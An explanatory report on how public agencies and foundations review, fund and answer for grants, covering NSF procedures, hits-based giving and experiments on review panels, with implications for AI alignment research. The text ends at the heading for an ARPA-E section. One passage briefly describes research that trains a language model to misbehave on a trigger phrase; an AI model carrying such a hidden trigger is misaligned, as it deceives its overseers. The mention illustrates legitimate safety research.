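# Peer review, accountability and risk tolerance in public and philanthropic science funding, and their effect on AI alignment research

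## How public agencies and foundations choose research grants and answer for them

Government agencies and charitable foundations fund much scientific research through grants, which give a researcher money for a project, usually by way of a university. Public agencies mostly choose projects by merit review, in which outside experts rate each proposal against published criteria and staff then recommend awards. Foundations spend private money and can choose almost as they like. Some also use expert panels, while others let a few employees fund projects that will probably fail.

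Funding procedures matter most when nobody can show a project's worth in advance, as is the case for much alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers or users intend. Governments and foundations both fund it, sometimes jointly through a single call for proposals, known as a co-funded call. Their procedures may shape which alignment topics get support, or the funders may simply disagree about what is worth studying. To tell which, one needs to know how a proposal moves through each kind of institution and who bears the consequences when a project fails.

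### A proposal at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. *Chapter III* of the 2023 edition of its proposal guide explains its review procedure to applicants. Staff check that each proposal meets the formal rules, then pass it to a program officer, who handles it and recommends whether to fund it. At some other funders, program officers make that decision themselves. NSF's program officers are specialists in their fields, and some are academics on temporary leave from their universities.

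The officer then picks outside experts, usually three to ten, who may write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. NSF asks them to judge intellectual merit, meaning the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, meaning the potential to benefit society. For both criteria, they consider whether the ideas are original or potentially transformative, and whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success. A bold theoretical proposal may do well on originality but badly on the plan.

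Reviewers advise the staff, who decide. A program officer can depart from the reviewers' ratings, and NSF has long told its officers to look beyond them. NSF's *Phase II*, a 2009 web page, lists factors they may weigh, including whether risky work might transform a field and the mix of projects the agency already supports. Discretion here means this power to fund against, or without, reviewers' ratings. The officer recommends an award or a refusal to the division director, who traditionally gives final approval on the scientific side. "Their main job is to concur on grant recommendations," a former employee told *Science* in *NSF faces radical shake up* (2025). The process up to this point can take six months. The grants office then spends up to about another month reviewing the applicant's finances and management, and only a grants officer can commit the government's money. Researchers who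 hire an assistant because a program officer sounded encouraging therefore do so at their own risk.

NSF loosened parts of this procedure in December 2025. In a staff memorandum, NSF (2025) lowered the usual minimum from three reviews to two and let officers recommend an award without panel discussion, citing a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) confirms that one of the two reviewers may be an NSF employee. The same notice raised the ceiling on exploratory grants, which staff can make without outside review, from $300,000 to $400,000.

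So officers gained discretion relative to reviewers, but not obviously relative to their superiors. The memorandum also requires NSF's chief science officer to sign off on awards for conferences, in line with a presidential order on grant oversight. NSF has since dissolved its divisions into smaller sections, and the American Educational Research Association reported in *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026) that career staff at the head of each directorate now answer for grant-making decisions. The formal rules do not show how often officers use their discretion, or for what.

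### A proposal at a foundation

A private foundation in the United States usually starts with one donor, who permanently gives it money and receives a tax deduction. A board, which often includes the donor and relatives, then controls the money. The board can choose whether to hire program officers, and no law requires it to consult experts or explain why it rejects a proposal.

A private foundation's legal duties concern how it handles its money, not whether the research it funds succeeds. It must pay out roughly 5 percent of the value of its investments each year and avoid deals that enrich its insiders. It must also supervise grants more closely when the recipient is not a public charity. Every year it files a public tax return, Form 990-PF, which lists its grants by recipient and amount. A breach can bring special taxes, sometimes on individual managers, and a state attorney general can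 sue a board that misuses charitable funds.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that donors can judge each project themselves, trust people they have chosen, or trust a process such as a scoring panel. He thought processes were excellent for funders who want to minimise the risk of looking unfair or backing poor work, as he said governments often do. He preferred trusting people for unusual bets. Karnofsky was describing a different kind of funder from his own, and NSF's officers have more freedom than his account of processes suggests.

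In 2017, a program officer at Open Philanthropy who knew the field would generally question a researcher about a proposal and write up the case for a grant. Karnofsky and Tuna read the write-up, asked about anything that seemed odd, and decided whether to approve the grant. They wanted to understand and be excited about at least half of each officer's grants. For another 40 percent, they only needed to see how someone with more context might find the grant exciting. For the last 10 percent, they would defer completely to the officer as long as the possible harm was manageable. Once they found a plan sensible, they tended to give the money without restrictions in case the plan changed.

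In the current version of *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of its approach, Coefficient Giving explains that senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to specialists, and that experienced staff can approve some grants themselves. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

### Who can punish whom

Three kinds of accountability run through both institutions, and a failed project means something different under each.

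Scientific accountability is accountability to other researchers, who can reject a paper or give the next proposal a lower score. NSF expects its grantees to carry out the activities they described and document the results, but they break no rule if their hypothesis turns out to be false.

Financial accountability concerns how the grantee spent the money. Under the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200), the US rules on spending, documenting and auditing federal grants, an agency can disallow a cost, demand repayment or end an award. In serious cases the government can bar an organisation from further federal money. The penalties fall on the university or nonprofit that holds the grant. Passing an audit depends on a project's records rather than its results, so even a brilliant project may fail if records are missing.

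US science agencies answer politically to Congress, which can cut their budgets, and to the president, who can replace their leaders. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, as NPR reported in *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026). The administration had earlier tried to cut $4.7 billion from NSF's budget of about $9 billion. Researchers can also lose funding, as in 2025, when NSF cancelled almost 1,400 grants worth more than $1 billion in three weeks, according to Science.

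FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages in which an affiliate of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office wrote that the White House had sent him a list of grants to end because they related to misinformation. A political penalty like this follows from a grant's topic, so it can hit a project that is going well. An official who wants to avoid it has to think about how a grant's title will sound, which is a separate concern from whether the work will succeed.

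In a foundation, the donor holds nearly all the power to punish, and can dismiss an officer or stop funding a grantee that may have no other source of income. Scientists can criticise a donor's choices and journalists can mock them, but nobody can take away the donor's money because a legal grant failed.

### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued for using this freedom for hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail because the few successes are expected to make up for the failures. He wrote that the organisation was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000.

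Karnofsky drew his evidence from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. One such success could outweigh many failures. Karnofsky granted that survivorship bias may affect these examples, since people remember the successes, but he did not think he had drawn them from a very large pool.

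Karnofsky concluded from this argument that a hits-based funder should not demand strong evidence before funding, defer to expert opinion (though it should know what experts think), go to great lengths to avoid controversy, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff who were thinking about the public write-up would avoid grants that were complicated to justify, so other employees wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He also accepted that outsiders would often see the organisation as overconfident and stuck in a bubble of like-minded friends, and that they would sometimes be right.

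A small example shows what is at stake. The units of benefit can be anything, provided they are the same in both columns.

| | Safe grant | Risky grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% |
| Benefit if it succeeds | 3 | 50 |
| Expected value of one grant | 2.7 | 5 |
| Expected total from ten grants | 27 | 50 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | about 35% |

The 35 percent chance that all ten risky grants fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times. A donor who looks at the whole portfolio can accept this risk, because in the other 65 percent of cases at least one risky grant succeeds and brings in 50, while ten safe grants can bring in at most 30. With fifty risky grants, the chance that all of them fail drops to about half a percent.

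An official whose superiors look at grants one at a time may be questioned about the nine in ten risky grants that fail. Suppose the official gets credit for the benefit of each grant but loses *k* units for each failure. The safe grant is then worth 2.7 − 0.1*k* to the official and the risky one 5 − 0.9*k*, so the official prefers the safe grant once *k* exceeds about 2.9, which is roughly the benefit of one ordinary success. If superiors also give the same credit for every success, large or small, the official should choose the safe grant however small the penalty.

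The table understates the donor's risk in two ways. First, the 35 percent chance that all ten projects fail assumes that they fail independently. If all ten rest on one shared assumption about how advanced AI will work, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of total failure approaches 90 percent. Second, someone has to estimate each project's 10 percent chance of success. If the true figure is 5 percent, the risky grant is worth 2.5, less than the safe one. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean toward lower-risk work.

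The current statement keeps the example of the two $1 million grants but drops the sentence about work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail. It adds successes, including early support for the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also lists disappointments, such as genetic technology against malaria that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. The funder chose these examples from its own grants, so they cannot show how the whole portfolio has performed.

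An agency could in principle adopt the donor's way of counting. In *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), the National Science Board recommended that NSF give its program directors as much power as possible over decisions and the make-up of their portfolios. The White House dismissed the board about four months later.

Foundations have a milder form of the official's problem. Karnofsky observed that program officers who must persuade a donor often recommend grants they can easily justify over those they think best. This can make a private funder cautious even when no auditor or senator oversees it.

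### What makes alignment work hard to judge

Speculative alignment work is alignment research, often theoretical, that rests on contested assumptions and that nobody can soon test on existing systems. An example would be a mathematical theory of how an AI agent could rely on a successor more intelligent than itself. Reviewers can check the proofs today, but they cannot check whether advanced AI will resemble the idealised agents in them. If it does not, the work could be useless even if every theorem is correct.

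A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success. The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. For example, researchers might train a language model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, then test whether further safety training removes the habit. Even if no one disputes their measurements, specialists can still disagree about whether studying a deliberately planted habit helps them understand one that might arise unplanned in a stronger system, and the field has no agreed way to settle the question.

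That experiment is still legible research, meaning research whose quality an outsider can judge quickly by familiar standards, such as experiments on public models. A reviewer from another branch of computer science can see whether the controls are adequate. Assurance research is even easier to assess, because it involves testing, verifying or certifying that a given AI system meets a stated safety requirement, and that requirement sets the standard of success. An example is a proof that the software steering a drone will never bring it within two metres of a person.

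Both public and private funders ask how a project's success will be judged. NSF's reviewers look for a mechanism to assess success. Coefficient Giving says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and that it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. The theory of successors would be hard to fit to either test. Only Coefficient Giving's grants can show how strictly it applies this policy, but the statement alone makes it hard to class private funders as bold and public ones as timid.

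### The institutional explanation and where proposals drop out

According to the institutional explanation, review, audit and political exposure determine which alignment topics funders support, rather than funders' views of what matters. A public agency might think speculative theory is important but still fund assurance research, because reviewers tend to rate theory poorly and it is awkward to defend before a committee. The rival explanation is that the agency's staff consider assurance research more useful.

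If procedures do the work, they must do it somewhere in particular. A proposal can drop out at five points.

1. The wording of the call. NSF returns a proposal without review if it does not respond to the funding opportunity or contains too little for reviewers to assess. If a call asks for guarantees about a working system, a theorist has nothing to send.

2. Eligibility. Funders may restrict a call to certain kinds of organisation or certain countries. Short of a bar, NSF warns that a group with no active NSF award in the past five years may face additional review and delay, as may a proposal that involves a private co-funder. Both conditions could easily apply to a small alignment nonprofit. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, counts individual researchers with speculative ideas among its grantees.

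3. The applicant's decision not to apply. NSF estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours. It receives more than 43,000 a year and makes about 8,300 awards, by the figures in R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, which works out at some 620 hours of applicants' time for every award. A researcher who expects reviewers to dislike the idea has good reason to spend those hours elsewhere.

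4. Scoring. Reviewers may mark down a proposal for its novelty or its thin plan, and the officer may decline to overrule them. Whether panels in fact penalise novel work is a question that researchers have studied by experiment.

5. Conditions after the award. A grantee has to keep records, satisfy auditors and live with the possibility of cancellation, and may refuse the money or give it up. In July 2026 NSF published a draft policy under which it could end an award because of "changes in priorities", according to Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*. The agency dropped the plan in November, at least for the time being, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*.

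Reviewers leave scores that someone could later study only at the fourth point. A researcher who reads a call and decides not to apply leaves no record, so an agency's award statistics could suggest that it treats theorists fairly even if it had discouraged most of them from applying. At the first point, a narrow call may reflect fear of what Congress will say or the staff's sincere view of what is useful, and the text of the call would be the same in both cases. Better evidence would come from funders who share a view of the problem but choose grants differently, or from a funder whose topics changed while its procedure stayed the same.

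## How review panels score novel proposals: the National Institutes of Health and experiments with reviewers

Researchers know more about scoring than about any other stage at which a proposal can drop out. Critics say review panels prefer safe work to new ideas, but this is hard to test. A low score for a novel proposal may be right or wrong, and if the funder rejects the project, usually nobody finds out which. Some researchers have therefore checked whether scores predict what funded projects later produce. Others have run experiments in which they controlled who read which proposal, or what reviewers knew of each other's opinions, and measured how the scores changed.

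### Scores and later results at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, follows its reviewers more closely than NSF does. Between 1980 and 2008, up to three members of an expert panel first read each application, and the panel dropped the weakest 40 to 50 percent without discussion. The whole panel then discussed and scored the rest. NIH averaged the members' scores and converted the average into a percentile that ranked the application against others the panel had seen, where lower was better. Its institutes mostly funded applications in percentile order until the money ran out.

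The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched 137,215 grants from those years to the papers, citations and patents that followed. They left out rejected applications, because a grant itself helps a researcher to publish. Panels could also appear to judge proposals well just by favouring famous scientists, who would publish well anyway, so Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and university. Grants with scores about ten percentile points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers. Without the adjustment for the applicant's background, the gap in citations was about 20 percent, so reputation explains less than half of the pattern.

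The gap was wider for the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers: a score ten points worse was associated with 22 percent fewer of them. Li and Agha took this as evidence against the claim that panels overlook risky projects with great potential. Reviewers "do on average have a clue", the economist Lars Lefgren, who was not an author, said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

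This relationship holds only on average. Another team reanalysed 102,740 of the grants, as the trade magazine Lab Manager reported. Among grants in the best 20 percentiles, they found that each percentile point worse went with about ten fewer citations, but that the score explained only about 1 percent of the differences in productivity between grants. Both results can hold because grants vary so much. The median grant in Li and Agha's data led to 116 citations and the mean grant to 291, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 574. A ten-point difference in score corresponds to about 96 citations. That matters across thousands of grants, but it is little help to an official with two good proposals and money for one. NIH has to make many such choices, since it funded only 14 percent of applications in 2013.

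Neither analysis could include the projects that NIH turned down. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because the funded grants with better scores produced more hits. That inference is weaker for kinds of proposals that panels nearly always reject, because hardly any of them would be in the data. Citations also come from the same community that supplies the reviewers. If a whole field undervalues an idea, its members will score the proposal poorly and then fail to cite the paper, and the score will look accurate.

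### What reviewers do with an unfamiliar idea

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by having many people score the same proposals. In a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at a US medical school, they recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on the disease, and gave each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals at random. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

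The team hired a librarian to tag the proposals with standard medical keywords, then measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal by comparing these with the keywords on the reviewer's own papers. The reviewers closest to a topic gave scores about one point lower than those farthest from it. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the closeness itself must have caused the difference. Ranking the proposals by the scores of only the closest experts moved the average proposal 32 places out of 150.

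Boudreau and colleagues concluded that experts are stricter with proposals close to their own work because they notice more of what could go wrong. Any scientist can often see a proposal's promise, but a flaw in its method may be visible only to someone who has tried the method. If experts were instead guarding their territory against rivals, they should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close to their work and highly original, and the team found no sign of this. Nearly all reviewers became stricter as proposals came closer to their own work, and the effect grew smoothly.

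They measured novelty by listing every pair of keywords in a proposal and counting how many had never appeared together in the medical literature. For example, a proposal that joined thyroid disease to a technique from ocean chemistry would probably rate as highly novel. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate puts the gap between the least and the most novel proposal at about 2.7 points out of 10, but it uses only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university.

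This second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because researchers cannot assign novelty to a proposal at random and keep everything else about it the same. The penalty did not change when the team controlled for topic, length, and the author's publications and citations, among other things. But they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

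### A funder that asked for risk

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to fund basic research, is a test of whether a funder's stated aims can overcome this caution. Its founding mission was to fund "high risk/high gain" research. It reminded panel members of this at an introductory meeting, then left them free to decide whom to fund and how. Each panel first scored applicants' short proposals together with their CVs and let a little over a fifth of applicants through. It then read the full proposals and the opinions of outside reviewers, and about half of the remaining applicants won a grant.

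Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied 10,036 applications to the ERC from 2007 to 2013. They had no access to the proposals or the scores, so they looked at each applicant's publications from the previous five years. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and highly novel if it was in the top 1 percent of its field on this measure. About 14 percent of applicants had written a highly novel paper.

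In the raw figures these applicants did about as well as everyone else. A penalty appeared once the team compared researchers with similar numbers of publications and citations in similar fields and countries. By their estimate, an applicant who would otherwise have had a 10 percent chance of a grant had about a 7 percent chance after writing a highly novel paper. Highly cited researchers were penalized too, though they still did better than applicants with neither highly cited nor highly novel papers. The penalty was largest for researchers early in their careers. In the journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) add that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions.

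The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, replied in Science|Business, a news service on research policy. She pointed out that unusual combinations of journals capture only one kind of novelty, that many such applicants did win grants, and that established researchers and those at top institutions showed no gap. The 2022 version of the study had also found a smaller penalty for established researchers. Leptin thought part of the effect came from proposals that span two fields, which the council already knew had a slightly lower chance of success. She also wrote that the council had removed feasibility from the first step of the evaluation because it worked against projects with breakthrough potential. One panel member had told an interviewer that people should not let the high-risk slogan make them forget feasibility.

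Early-career applicants who were rejected at the last stage wrote fewer highly novel papers afterwards. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these researchers had concluded that funders do not reward novelty. If so, panel scores do not show the full effect of panels, because researchers adjust their work before the next panel sees it.

Veugelers and colleagues describe a pattern similar to the ERC's in a French programme for new areas of research and a Swiss one for breakthrough work across disciplines. In both, researchers with a record of novel papers were more likely to apply. The French panels were no more likely to fund them than other applicants, and the Swiss panels were less likely. But removing the panel does not necessarily lead to more funding for risky work. Under one former NSF programme, officers could make small grants for such work without outside review, and they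 routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

### How a panel arrives at one number

Reviewers on many panels learn each other's scores before they settle on their own. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this in two medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal online, then saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other experts. The reviewer could then change the original score.

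Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.73 points on average, on scales of eight or nine points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Part of this gap could be an artefact, since reviewers who start near the top of the scale have more room to fall. The gap was narrower among reviewers with middling scores, who could be shown either lower or higher ones. Relative to reviewers who saw scores like their own, they moved down by 0.66 or up by 0.50. In the second competition, Lane and colleagues also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores mostly wrote about the proposal, often about weaknesses they now noticed. Those who had seen scores like their own more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others.

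Lane and colleagues argue that sharing scores therefore favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not vary how novel the proposals were, so it is an inference that harsher scores lead to less novel research. Their reviewers also never spoke to each other, so a face-to-face panel might behave differently.

Then the funder has to combine the scores. Suppose four reviewers each rate a solid proposal and a divisive one from 1 to 10. All four think the solid proposal is good. Two think the divisive proposal is brilliant and two think it is poor.

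| | Solid proposal | Divisive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10, 10, 4, 2 |
| Average | 7 | 6.5 |
| Average without the lowest score | 7 | 8 |
| Highest score | 7 | 10 |

An agency that ranks proposals by average score funds the solid proposal. An agency that needs only one enthusiastic reviewer, or that ignores each proposal's lowest score, funds the divisive one. If the harshest reviewer had given the divisive proposal a 5 instead of a 2, its average would have been 7.25 and it would have won under every rule. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) see averaging as one explanation for public funders' caution, because agencies typically decide by a simple average and novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer.

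The reviewers' influence on each other hurts the divisive proposal slightly, but much less than averaging the scores does. If its two admirers lowered their scores by 0.73 and its two critics raised theirs by 0.46, the average would fall from 6.5 to about 6.4.

Averaging scores hurts novel proposals in particular only if reviewers disagree about them more than about others. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel fifth of the proposals they studied were no more spread out than scores for the rest. The reviewers tended to agree in marking the most novel proposals down, and where that happens, a rule that favours proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer may not help. A funder can change how it combines scores if novel work splits opinion, but if nearly everyone underrates it, the funder has to change what reviewers look for or rely on someone else's judgement.

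Average scores also depend more on chance when there are fewer reviewers. In the medical school experiment, individual scores were still typically off by about 1.7 points after the team adjusted for proposal quality and reviewer strictness. If that is typical, chance would shift the average of four reviews by about 0.85 points and the average of two by about 1.2. NSF's new minimum of two reviews therefore leaves more to chance, unless program officers use their discretion.

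### What panels are good for, and where a lottery might help

A funder who lets one enthusiastic reviewer decide will back many weak proposals, because most novel proposals are not good. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are excellent, and that each of four reviewers, judging independently, gives an excellent proposal a 10 half the time and a weak one a 10 only 5 percent of the time. A funder who backs every proposal with at least one 10 will fund, on average, 4.7 of the 5 excellent proposals and about 18 of the 95 weak ones. A funder who requires at least two 10s will make about five grants, of which 3.4 go to excellent proposals.

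So the generous rule funds about 17.5 more grants to gain 1.25 more excellent projects, or 14 extra grants for each extra excellent project. A hits-based funder might gladly pay for that, while an agency with a fixed budget and many decent proposals waiting might reasonably refuse.

Evidence on published work supports this, with a qualification. Veugelers and colleagues report that highly novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited and also to end up among the least cited. Their average citation count is higher too, but it is probably too high a guide to the return on funding novel projects, because it leaves out projects that failed before anyone wrote them up.

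Panels also make favouritism harder, because a member has to persuade others, whereas an officer or donor who decides alone can back friends, perhaps without noticing. But panels do not prevent it entirely. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Li, who found that NIH committees were more likely to fund applicants who had cited their members' work. Decisions about these applicants also tracked the quality of the research more closely, so the committees apparently favoured people they knew but also judged their work more accurately. At the medical school, where reviewers did not know who had written each proposal, they were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise.

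In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, which is the part of the job they do best. The funder may also pick a few outstanding ones, and it draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy have both awarded grants this way. The main argument for it is that scores are a poor guide to quality near the cut-off. If two proposals are a few percentile points apart, the difference may be noise, so a draw between them loses almost nothing and spares the panel an argument. In the example above, the divisive proposal (6.5) would probably get into the draw and have the same chance as the solid one (7).

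A proposal that most reviewers disliked would never reach the draw, so a lottery does nothing for novel work that most reviewers underrate. It could still affect who applies, since a researcher with an odd idea may enter a lottery but not an ordinary competition. Lotteries also let a funder measure what its money achieved by following both winners and losers, because only luck separates the two groups in the draw. To learn whether the panel would have chosen better than chance, the funder would also have to let the panel pick some of the winners from the same pool and compare the results.

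### A field without settled experts

Nearly all this evidence comes from mature sciences, mostly medicine. Boudreau and colleagues caution that their reviewers were all accomplished medical researchers, whose specialties were more like neighbouring subfields than separate disciplines. Alignment research differs from these conditions more than most fields do, and some of the results should apply to it better than others.

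The effects of seeing other reviewers' scores and of averaging probably carry over to alignment research, because they depend on how people react to criticism and on arithmetic, neither of which requires a mature field. Averaging may do more harm in a pre-paradigmatic field, where reviewers can disagree about whether a question is worth asking as well as about the quality of the work. A reviewer who thinks future AI agents will look nothing like a theory's idealised agents might give the theory a 2 however good the mathematics is, while a colleague who accepts the premise might give it a 10.

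The claim that panel scores help predict a grant's success is harder to apply to AI alignment research. Li and Agha could check NIH's panels because biomedicine has many grants and an outcome that most people accept as a rough measure of success. For a theory about AI systems that do not yet exist, early citations mostly show how many other researchers share its assumptions. Even with the NIH results, nobody can say whether panels reviewing such theories predict their success.

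In alignment research, the finding on closeness may reverse. Outsiders at the medical school scored more generously because they saw fewer flaws, but they all agreed that endocrine disease was worth treating. A computer scientist from outside alignment may doubt that the problem is real and mark down everything that assumes it. The people closest to the work may be the applicants' friends and former colleagues, and hiding names does little good when they can recognise each other's ideas. A funder must choose between knowledgeable reviewers with a stake in the work and independent reviewers who may reject its premise. Open Philanthropy faced this choice when it sought reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

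The case for funding a proposal that only one reviewer loves is stronger when few reviewers can recognise good work. Suppose each reviewer in the example of 100 proposals spots an excellent one only 20 percent of the time. Requiring two 10s now catches about one of the five excellent proposals, while requiring only one 10 catches three. Each extra success takes about 9 additional grants instead of 14. The advantage disappears, however, if reviewers in a young field are also more likely to overrate weak ideas. If they give a weak proposal a 10 as often as an excellent one, their scores don't help the funder choose, and it could do as well by drawing lots among all 100.

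## Long grants and managers' discretion: the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and ARPA-E

Funders can use expert reviewers without letting them decide which projects to fund. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit that funds biomedical research, asks expert panels to pick scientists, then lets those scientists choose what to work on for years. ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy technology, has reviewers score every proposal but lets its managers overrule the scores. Economists have studied the results of both funders' grants, and their findings help separate the effect of being a public agency from that of selecting by panel.

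### Funding people and funding projects

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. NIH made the grant but urged him to drop the gene project, and he put nearly all his effort into it. He later wrote that his NIH money would have ended abruptly if the project had failed within the grant's term. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers told him, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

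Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take such risks more often when the funder makes failure less damaging. The standard NIH grant, the R01, paid for a defined project and typically came up for renewal after three to five years. Panels often wanted a lot of preliminary evidence before funding a project, and the money stopped if they declined to renew the grant.

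HHMI says it funds "people, not projects". In the 1990s universities nominated candidates, a jury of senior scientists chose among them, and HHMI appointed most of the winners for five years. These scientists could drop a line of work without asking anyone. For renewal they submitted their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent outsiders. If HHMI did not renew them, it funded them for two more years while they looked for other money.

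HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first. The sample has only 71 people, so this is a rough test, but the result fits HHMI's reputation for tolerating early failure.

In a theoretical model by Manso, tolerance of this kind can change what a rational scientist does. In a simplified example, a scientist has two grant terms and a familiar method that succeeds 60 percent of the time in either term. A new method has a 45 percent chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. A scientist who tries the new method in the first term learns whether it is sound, and can return to the familiar method in the second if it is not.

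| Expected successes over two terms | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| The funder guarantees both terms | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| The funder stops after a first-term failure | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The scientist should try the new method with a guarantee and stay with the familiar one without it, even though the guarantee doesn't change either method's odds of working. If a success with the new method is also worth more to science, a funder that stops early loses more than the table shows. In Manso's model, the funder should also reward long-run success, so that scientists keep making an effort, and give frequent feedback.

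### What changed after an HHMI appointment

HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so their later success is by itself weak evidence that the funding helped. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, so they compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of five prestigious early-career prizes. Those prizes were worth about a third of a typical NIH grant, so the winners still had to compete for NIH money.

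At the start, the HHMI scientists averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent in their field, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as publications, NIH funding and type of laboratory. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices, and left out 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. Their preferred method then compares how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

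By this method, HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, 55 percent more in the most-cited 5 percent, and 97 percent more in the most-cited 1 percent. The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, and the gap opened only in the fourth or fifth, so a funder that judged the scientists on a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

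The HHMI scientists also had more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They estimated the increase at 35 percent and took it as a sign of riskier research, since a funder that merely picked rising stars should not get more failures. But HHMI scientists published more papers of every kind, about 25 percent more in total by the methods that put the increase in flops at 31 to 37 percent, so the proportion of flops rose only slightly. Papers are also an incomplete measure of failure, because a project that collapses may produce none.

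Azoulay and colleagues found more direct evidence that the scientists changed topics. They compared the medical keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointment, and the overlap was about 10 percent lower for HHMI scientists than for the prize winners. The HHMI scientists' keywords were also slightly newer, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

Selection could still explain part of this. HHMI's jury read nominees' plans, which the economists could not see, and may have picked scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Self-selection by the scientists is less of a concern, because they could not apply for themselves and universities had few nomination slots.

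HHMI scientists had larger budgets than scientists on NIH grants, and they published no more papers per dollar. They may also have attracted better students. Even if the HHMI appointment caused the whole difference, the study cannot separate the effects of the longer term, the freedom to change topic, the feedback and the extra money, because HHMI provides them all together.

The HHMI scientists' later NIH applications do not clearly show whether NIH panels discourage exploration. HHMI scientists applied about 60 percent as often as the prize winners and, in the raw averages, received worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues read this as support for the idea that panels do discourage exploration, but their adjusted estimates have the opposite sign. Scientists with HHMI money may also put less work into their NIH applications.

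They did not recommend that NIH copy HHMI. Only exceptional scientists qualify for HHMI's program, and its reviews take up a lot of eminent people's time. NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions, and a defined project may be easier to defend to Congress than a bet on a person.

### Managers who overrule reviewers at ARPA-E

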